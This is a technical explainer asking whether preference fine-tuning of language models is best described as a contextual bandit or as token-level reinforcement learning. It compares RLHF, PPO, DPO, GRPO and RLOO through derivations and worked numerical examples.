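# Preference Fine-Tuning of Language Models: Bandit Problem or Reinforcement Learning?

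## How preference fine-tuning works and the two ways to describe it

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model to give the responses people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT.

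Reinforcement learning studies sequences of decisions in which each decision affects the situation the next one is made in. It is not obvious whether preference fine-tuning fits this description. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which looks like a sequence of decisions, but the person judging gives one verdict on the finished response. Many researchers therefore describe the task as a contextual bandit, a simpler kind of problem in which the learner makes one choice and sees how good it was.

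### From a comparison to a fine-tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of many language models. A person asks, "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answers "Jacob Zuma", a former president. Another answers that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. The comparison does not record how strongly the person preferred it or which words led to the choice.

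To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. When the two scores are equal, people pick each response half the time. They pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the gap between the scores is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms.

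The reward model is a second language model that learns to estimate these scores. Developers replace its final layer, which would normally output probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. If it gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's.

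In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, producing 6 to 36 comparisons for each, across a dataset of 33,000 prompts. These labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In cross-validation, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. The score used in the rest of the training is therefore an estimate of a judgement on which people often differ.

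The last step adjusts the language model to score well. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

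where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. At that price, a response that the new model produces eight times as readily as the old one incurs a charge of about 0.04 points of reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect: without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the scoring. One can write down the best policy for this objective exactly, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses that formula to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

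In the classical procedure, the language model generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that response. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the model. In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3.

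### One decision or many

A contextual bandit is a learning problem that proceeds in rounds. In each round the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward for it. *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on decision-making by language-model agents, specifies that the learner does not see the rewards of the other actions. The action has no influence on the next context. The goal is a high total reward over all rounds, so the learner has to balance trying uncertain actions against repeating those that have worked. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns about a machine only by pulling its arm.

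A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner seeks a policy that maximizes the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. Unlike a bandit, an MDP has transitions, so an action may be worth taking for the state it leads to, even if its immediate reward is zero.

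Both definitions fit the question about South Africa. Suppose the model answers "Jacob Zuma", where each name is one token and a special end marker closes the response, and the reward model gives this answer a score of 0.2. This example ignores the KL penalty.

| | Response-level view (contextual bandit) | Token-level view (MDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the learner starts | The question, as context | The question, as the first state |
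| Actions | One: the complete response | Three: "Jacob", "Zuma", the end marker |
| What an action changes | Nothing: the next prompt comes from the dataset | The text so far: after the first action the state is the question plus "Jacob" |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0, 0, then 0.2 at the end marker |

The token-level column follows the mapping in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with the reward placed as in *S2T-RLHF* (2026), zero at every step before the last. This MDP is unusual because its transitions are deterministic. Each new token is added to the text, so there are no unknown dynamics to learn, as there would be for a robot. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that virtually all implementations also omit discounting ($\gamma = 1$), because the score belongs to the whole response and there is no principled reason to give earlier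 tokens less of it.

A bandit is an MDP that lasts one step, and the three-step MDP above becomes a bandit if we treat the finished string as a single action. Both descriptions are therefore accurate, and the conversion loses no reward, but it changes the choice the learner faces. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculate that a sentence of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible versions. At the response level, the learner chooses once from $10^{94}$ actions, while at the token level it chooses from 50,000 actions twenty times and can apply what it learns about a good opening to every response that begins that way.

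The dispute is about which description explains and predicts more. If a response behaves like one indivisible action, working out which tokens earned the reward (credit assignment) should bring little gain. If the steps within it matter, an algorithm that treats them separately should learn faster or produce a better model. The answer can also depend on what counts as one action. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, treats a complete reply as one action. A task with a single reply is then a contextual bandit, while a conversation of several turns is an ordinary MDP because each reply affects what the agent sees next.

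### Feedback, objective and algorithm

Part of the disagreement comes from people using "bandit" for different parts of the same training run.

The term "bandit" can describe the feedback. A person or a reward model gives one judgement per response and does not score individual tokens. In a bandit problem, the learner sees the reward only for the action it takes, just as a user who rates one translation gives no rating for the others. A reward model loosens this restriction somewhat, since it can score as many responses to one prompt as the developer generates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that when the raw data are comparisons, the closer match is a dueling bandit, in which the learner takes at least two actions in the same context and finds out only which one won.

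The word "bandit" can also describe the objective. Expected reward minus the KL penalty is defined over prompts and complete responses, with no intermediate states. Prompts are drawn independently, so a response earns no reward for its effect on a later prompt.

Or it can describe the algorithm that updates the model, and here there is a real choice even when feedback and objective stay fixed. A bandit-style algorithm computes one advantage for the response, its reward minus some baseline such as the average reward for that prompt, and applies the same number to every token. A token-level algorithm trains a value function $V(s_t)$, which predicts the final reward from the text written so far, and gives each token its own advantage. In the simplified form that *S2T-RLHF* uses, with $\gamma = 1$, this is

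$$A_t \approx R(y) - V(s_t)$$

where $R(y)$ is the score of the complete response and $s_t$ is the text before token $t$. Take the Zuma answer again, with invented values. Before the model has written anything, the value function predicts 1.0, because the model usually gets this question right. After "Jacob" it predicts 0.3, and after "Zuma" 0.2. The final reward is 0.2. The advantages are then −0.8 for "Jacob", −0.1 for "Zuma" and 0 for the end marker, so nearly all the blame falls on the token where the answer went wrong. A bandit-style update with a baseline of 1.0 would give all three tokens −0.8, including the harmless end marker. The example flatters the value function, of course, by assuming that its predictions are accurate. Learning them takes a further large model and is difficult in its own right.

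InstructGPT can accurately be described as solving a bandit problem or as using sequential reinforcement learning, because its feedback and objective were those of a bandit but its updates worked token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls its setup a "bandit environment". The model responds to a random customer prompt, the reward model gives the response one score, and the episode ends. But the training used PPO with a value function that started as a copy of the reward model, and it applied the KL penalty at each token.

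### Where the two vocabularies came from

The bandit description is older than RLHF for large language models. Machine translation researchers wanted systems to learn from cheap user ratings instead of expensive reference translations. In their formulation, called bandit structured prediction, the system outputs a structured object, such as a sentence, and gets a score for that object only. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the approach from linear models to neural networks. Their system samples one translation, receives one score and adjusts the probability of the whole sequence in proportion to that score. They also gave a version that learns from pairwise preferences, and they described the earlier linear work as reinforcement learning on MDPs with a single state. When they adapted a French-to-English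 system to new domains, its BLEU score, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose by 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks.

In the same year, Nguyen and colleagues started from the same kind of feedback but took a reinforcement learning approach. They defined their task as an extension of contextual bandits, then recast it as an MDP in which every word is an action. They first tried a network that predicted the future reward of each possible next word. It gave no reasonable results, which they attributed partly to the reward arriving only when the translation was complete. A value function that predicted the final score from the words so far did improve their pre-trained systems. Both papers simulated "human" feedback using BLEU, so neither tested learning from live ratings. Together, though, they show that learning from bandit feedback does not require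 a bandit algorithm.

RLHF for language models grew out of work on control problems, such as the 2017 study in which Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of agents playing Atari games. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that researchers in this setting assume a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so a reward model fitted to the comparisons can assign credit to individual moves. For language, researchers dropped that assumption and had the reward model score the complete text, but they kept the sequential training algorithm. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four completions in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs of summaries in 2020. InstructGPT adopted PPO from the summarization work.

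The bandit label has since come back. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, argues that there is no marked algorithmic difference between the interactive translation systems of the 2010s and RLHF for large language models. Liu and colleagues report that many RLHF methods now treat the problem as a contextual bandit. The label has also spread to training on tasks with checkable answers, which differs from learning preferences. Two papers from January 2026, *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* and *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, use bandit models for responses that are simply right or wrong. On such tasks, a reward of 1 shows that no better response exists, which a preference score of 1.2 cannot show. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* also notes that language is an awkward fit for the bandit model because the set of actions is huge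 and the actions are correlated.

Both views are still in use. In the edition of his textbook dated 29 November 2026, Lambert gives PPO with a learned value function as the standard example of the token-level view. His example of bandit-style training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which evaluates each response relative to others for the same prompt. He adds, however, that many GRPO implementations still include a separate KL term for every token.

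## When the two descriptions give the same answer

The best policy is the same whether we treat a response as one action (a bandit problem) or as a sequence of token choices (an MDP), if the training setup meets four conditions. Appending a token must have only one possible result, the response must be judged at the end, later rewards must not be discounted, and the next prompt must not depend on the last response. InstructGPT's setup met all four. Dropping some of these conditions weakens the reduction from MDP to bandit more than dropping others.

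### The four premises

Because appending a token is deterministic, a sequence of token choices leads to exactly one response, whose probability is the product of the token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every rule for choosing tokens gives a distribution over responses, and any distribution over responses can be factored into next-token probabilities, so the learner has the same set of policies to choose from in both views. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) adds the technical condition that generation always ends, which developers guarantee by setting a maximum length.

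If transitions are random, for instance because a user or a tool replies partway through, the learner chooses only its own part of the text. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that if one ignores this and reweights whole sequences by their reward, the value of reaching an uncertain next state $s'$ becomes $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(V(s')/\beta)]$ instead of the average $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth −10 otherwise. Its average value is −8, but with $\beta = 1$ the first formula gives about 7.7, so the learner would favor this risky action as if it could influence the odds. The two formulas agree when only one next state is possible. The theory in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) covers any MDP with a random starting state and deterministic transitions,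 even if the learner doesn't know the transitions in advance.

The second premise puts the whole reward at the end marker. The token rewards then add up to the score of the response, and the two objectives have the same value for every policy, as Han and Hu show. This premise is the easiest to do without when finding the best policy. If a developer scored each token, one could treat the sum of the scores as the reward for a single action. The best policy would be the same, but the bandit learner would lose the individual scores, which might have helped it learn. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) accordingly names the level of the reward, token or sentence, as the main difference between the two formulations.

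Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) give a slightly different list in *RL in Name Only?*. Studying maths tasks with checkable answers, they argue that two assumptions reduce the MDP to a contextual bandit. The first, that a state is just the tokens so far, is close to the premise about appending. The second, that training divides the final reward evenly among the tokens, describes an algorithm and isn't needed for the reduction. PPO with a value function divides the credit unevenly and still optimises the same objective.

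Discounting weakens the equivalence more. In the return formula in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), the final score of a response of $H$ tokens is multiplied by $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 100-token answer keeps 37% of its score and a 20-token answer keeps 82%, so a 20-token answer scored 0.5 would beat a 100-token answer scored 1. One could still treat the discounted score as the reward for a single action, but the KL penalty is harder to fit into that description. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that with $\gamma = 1$, applying the penalty at every state is equivalent to applying it to the complete sequence. With a discount, the penalties on later tokens shrink, so their sum no longer equals the penalty on the complete sequence. Levine also shows that discounting is equivalent to giving the episode a probability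 of $1-\gamma$, at each step, of moving to a state from which no further reward is possible. Discounting therefore reintroduces the randomness that the first premise excludes.

The last premise, that prompts are independent, lets the learner treat each prompt separately. Without it, a response could be worth choosing because of the prompt it leads to. For example, a clarifying question might score poorly by itself but lead to a better answer later.

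### The best policy for a complete response

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over complete responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

To find its maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by a constant $Z(x)$, the normalizer, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

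$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving the first equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this into $J$, and the reference model cancels:

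$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

When two responses have equal rewards, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) proves a version of this for groups of strings that have the same effect: the best policy shifts probability between groups but keeps the relative probabilities of the strings within each group. When one response has a higher reward, the best policy multiplies its odds over the other by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is the difference in reward. For a gap of one point, this factor is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, at InstructGPT's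 $\beta = 0.02$.

### The same policy, one token at a time

In the token-level view, the learner has to know what each partial response is worth. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward obtainable from the text $s$ onwards, minus the KL charges still to come. (The value function in a PPO run predicts the reward under the current model instead of the best one.) Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the worth of adding token $a$ to $s$. A finished response has $V^* = 0$. Everything else follows from the soft Bellman equations:

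$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s')$$

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first line contains no average over next states because each token leads to only one next state. The second and third apply the result for complete responses to the choice of a single token, with $V^*(s)$ replacing $\beta \log Z$. The equations are called "soft" because $V^*$ approaches the value of the best token only as $\beta$ shrinks. We solve them backwards, starting from finished responses.

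To compare the two routes, multiply the token probabilities along a response. The exponents add up to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \big[r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big] = \frac{r(x,y) - V^*(s_0)}{\beta}$$

because every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The response therefore has probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big((r(x,y) - V^*(s_0))/\beta\big)$. Since $V^*(s_0) = \beta \log Z(x)$, this is the response-level formula again. A discount factor would leave a remainder at every step.

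For example, suppose there are two tokens, a and b, and every response has length two. The reference model is uniform, $\beta = 1$, and the reward is 1 for "aa" and 0 for anything else. At the response level, "aa" has weight $e$ and the other three responses each have weight 1, so the best policy writes "aa" with probability $e/(e+3) \approx 0.475$.

The token-level calculation works backward from the last token. After a first "a", $V^* = \log(\tfrac12 e + \tfrac12) = 0.620$. After a first "b", no reward is possible, so $V^* = 0$. At the start, $V^* = \log(\tfrac12 e^{0.620} + \tfrac12) = 0.357$. The first token is "a" with probability $\tfrac12 e^{0.620-0.357} = 0.650$, and after that "a" the second is "a" with probability $\tfrac12 e^{1-0.620} = 0.731$.

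| Response | Response level | Token level | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | $e/(e+3)$ | 0.650 × 0.731 | 0.475 |
| ab | $1/(e+3)$ | 0.650 × 0.269 | 0.175 |
| ba | $1/(e+3)$ | 0.350 × 0.500 | 0.175 |
| bb | $1/(e+3)$ | 0.350 × 0.500 | 0.175 |

The two descriptions match only if the token-level learner takes later rewards into account. The first "a" earns no reward by itself, so a learner that considered only immediate rewards would leave its probability at 0.5 and write "aa" only 37% of the time. Treating a whole response as one bandit action therefore doesn't mean that each token can be treated as a separate bandit action.

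### Two derivations of DPO

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so developers cannot simply compute the best policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it by running the formula backwards. They express the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and insert it into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. With $h_\theta(x,y)$ as shorthand for the scaled log ratio $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ of the model in training, the result is the DPO loss:

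$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with $h_\theta$ in place of the score. Developers can minimize it on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new responses during training. $\beta$ determines how far the model has to move from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model represents a one-point advantage of the Ramaphosa answer over the Zuma answer by multiplying the reference model's odds in favor of the Ramaphosa answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

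This derivation treats the response as one action throughout. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, saw a mismatch with classical RLHF, which learns its reward as a bandit would but optimizes it token by token. They start instead from a Bradley–Terry model in which the score of a response is the sum of its token rewards. From the soft Bellman equations,

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

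The values cancel when summed over a response, except for $V^*(s_0)$. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ drops out of the comparison just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. This leaves the sum of the token log ratios, which equals the log ratio of the complete response.

The two derivations therefore produce the same loss, so training on the same data with the same settings produces the same model. The token-level derivation also gives an interpretation of each token's scaled log ratio. At the optimum, this ratio equals $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the advantage of choosing that token given the text before it.

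### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

The token-level derivation relies on a bijection between token rewards and optimal Q-functions. Given the rewards, one can compute every $Q^*$ by working backwards from the finished responses. Given $Q^*$, the second Bellman equation yields $V^*$, and subtraction recovers the reward, $r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s')$. In a general MDP this bijection can fail. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a Q-function does not determine how the reward for an action is divided among its possible next states. This ambiguity does not arise when a token can lead to only one text.

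Rafailov and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that the logits of any language model, its raw scores for the next token, are the optimal Q-function for some reward. They fold the term $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into $Q^*$, so that the best policy becomes a softmax of $Q^*/\beta$. Language models already use a softmax to turn their logits into probabilities, so their logits can play the role of $Q^*/\beta$. The result also covers an untrained model that writes gibberish, so the reward need not be a sensible one.

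Comparisons do not single out one token reward, however. Choose any potential function $\Phi$, which gives each partial text a number and each finished response zero, and change the rewards to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a complete response, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every response to that prompt. The differences in total reward between responses therefore don't change, and neither do the predicted preferences or the best policy.

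In the two-token example, the original rewards for "aa" are 0 and then 1. Using $V^*$ as the potential changes them to 0.263 and 0.380, which add up to 0.643. Each of the other three responses totals −0.357, so "aa" is still one point ahead. Comparisons between complete responses therefore can't show whether the reward for the first "a" is 0 or 0.263, however many are collected. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for discounted MDPs with unlimited data and people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of complete trajectories leave only this ambiguity, apart from rewards on steps that never occur. Comparing fragments of trajectories would remove the ambiguity.

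The changed rewards are the ones DPO represents, because they equal the token log ratios, such as $\log(0.650/0.5) = 0.263$. Under them, $V^*$ is zero after every partial text, so a learner that considered only the immediate reward would now choose correctly. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this form for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The reward for a token is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference model's, which lets the student treat each token as a separate problem. A preference score that arrives at the end of a response does not have this form, so we have to find $V^*$ first or find the best policy another way.

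### Inference towards a target distribution

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) offers a third reading of the same objective. Bayesian inference updates a prior distribution using evidence to produce a posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the two-token example, "aa" has a prior probability of 0.25, its evidence is $e$ times that of each alternative, and its posterior probability is 0.475. The earlier equation for $J(\pi)$ shows that training minimizes the KL divergence between the model and this posterior, which statisticians call variational inference.

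Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it among the top responses if they tie. In the example, it would write "aa" every time. Even perfect exploration and a perfect reward would not prevent this collapse, because variety does not increase expected reward. They also cite Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a different divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, yet obtains results comparable to those of the KL-penalized method. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

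This is a good account of why the penalty belongs in the objective, but it does not settle whether a response is one action or many. Korbak and colleagues work with complete sequences and write that language models have no notion of state. Levine, however, derives soft Bellman equations from the same kind of inference, and the derivation is exact when transitions are deterministic. The account is more useful for separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A developer who wants a model never to swear can define the target as the original model with all swearing responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. The developer can then approximate that target by fine-tuning, or by generating responses until one passes a filter. If the model still swears, the developer can check whether the problem lies in the target or the approximation.

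Proponents of the Bayesian reading acknowledge that it does not explain why the average reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help with choosing settings such as the learning rate.

### What a shared optimum leaves undecided

These results identify the policy that perfect training would reach, but that policy is hard to compute under either description. $Z(x)$ sums over all responses, and $V^*(s)$ is a similar sum over all the ways to continue $s$. Both sums are easy to compute with four responses and infeasible with $10^{94}$. Token-level algorithms therefore estimate values from samples, and DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$ only because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

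Sampling adds noise to the updates without changing the optimal policy. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from every reward does not change the best policy either, but Rafailov and colleagues warned in the original DPO paper that omitting this term can make the updates noisy enough to destabilize training. The two views can also give different updates when the samples come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. Han and Hu show that correcting for this difference once per response estimates a different gradient than correcting for it at each token, although the objective is the same.

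A shared optimum also does not show how many samples a learner needs. The advantage of splitting up a response depends on whether its parts carry information about the reward. If the reward in the example counted the number of a's, discovering the value of a first "a" would help with both "aa" and "ab". With the actual reward, only "aa" earns anything, so a token-level learner has to find it by chance, just as a bandit learner does.

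Real training also stops before it reaches the optimal policy. At InstructGPT's $\beta$, a one-point increase in reward would raise a response's relative probability under that policy by a factor of $5 \times 10^{21}$, and practical runs are unlikely to get near such a distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that the Bayesian result describes a limit and only suggests how models behave in practice. It adds that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

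DPO and PPO had the same objective and the same best policy in an experiment from the original DPO paper, but they produced different models. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. DPO's inventors ran this comparison, and a better-tuned PPO might have narrowed the gap.

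## The case that one action per response is enough

Algorithms that share an optimum can still differ in how close they get to it in practice. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that preference fine-tuning loses nothing by treating the complete response as one action, and that most of what PPO does token by token is unnecessary. The paper supports this with algebra and experiments, and the algebra holds up better than the comparison with PPO for which the paper is best known.

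### Four update rules

The algorithms in this dispute are all policy gradient methods, which change the model's parameters $\theta$ step by step to make better-scoring responses more probable. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. With a complete response as the action, its update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more probable. $R$ is the response's score minus its KL penalty, and $b$ is the baseline, for which Ahmadian and colleagues used the average of all rewards so far in the run. A baseline that does not depend on the response reduces noise without changing the average update, because probabilities add up to 1 and the model cannot make every response more probable at once. If every reward lay between 10 and 11, a learner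 without a baseline would make whichever response it sampled more probable.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) draws $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

GRPO also compares responses within a group, but it subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

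$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

It gives $\hat A_i$ to every token of response $i$, then averages over the response's $|y_i|$ tokens, which multiplies each token's contribution by $1/|y_i|$.

PPO calculates a separate advantage for each token and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

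where $\rho_t$ is the token's importance weight, and clipping removes the incentive to move it far from 1. GRPO borrows this clipping. The advantage comes from a learned value function $V$ through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which with $\gamma = 1$ is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R - V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$ each token is credited only with the change in predicted reward it causes, a practice called bootstrapping. Lower values of $\lambda$ make the updates less noisy but more affected by errors in the value function.

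The earlier "Jacob Zuma" answer scored 0.2, with no KL penalty. Suppose the model also wrote three answers naming Ramaphosa, each scoring 1.2, and the average reward so far is 1.0.

| Algorithm | Baseline | "Jacob" | "Zuma" | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| RLOO | 1.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| GRPO, after dividing by length | 0.95 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
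| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0$ | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0 |

### One number for every token

The first three rows repeat a single number because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Multiplying the left side by $R - b$ multiplies every term on the right by $R - b$, so a response-level update is a token-level update that gives every token the same weight.

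A token-level policy gradient normally weights each token by the rewards that come after it, since a token cannot affect earlier rewards. But when the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, the later rewards add up to $R$ at every token. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, identify this as the step that yields the core formula of both RLOO and GRPO. The response-level and token-level learners then differ only in their baselines. The response-level baseline stays fixed, while the token-level baseline, $V(s_t)$, changes as the text grows.

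The KL penalty complicates this slightly. A token-level learner updates each token using only the penalties from that token on, while a response-level learner uses the penalties from the whole response. But the earlier penalties are already fixed when the model chooses token $t$, so, like a baseline, they don't change the average update, though they do add noise.

With equal weights, the harmless end marker in the example gets the same −0.8 as "Jacob", but this misplaced penalty averages out over many samples. Suppose everything the model might write after "Jacob Zuma" scores 0.2. Each possible next token then gets −0.8 whenever the model samples it, and these penalties cancel because the tokens' probabilities cannot all fall together. "Jacob" and, to a lesser degree, "Zuma" do have better alternatives, so both become less probable on average.

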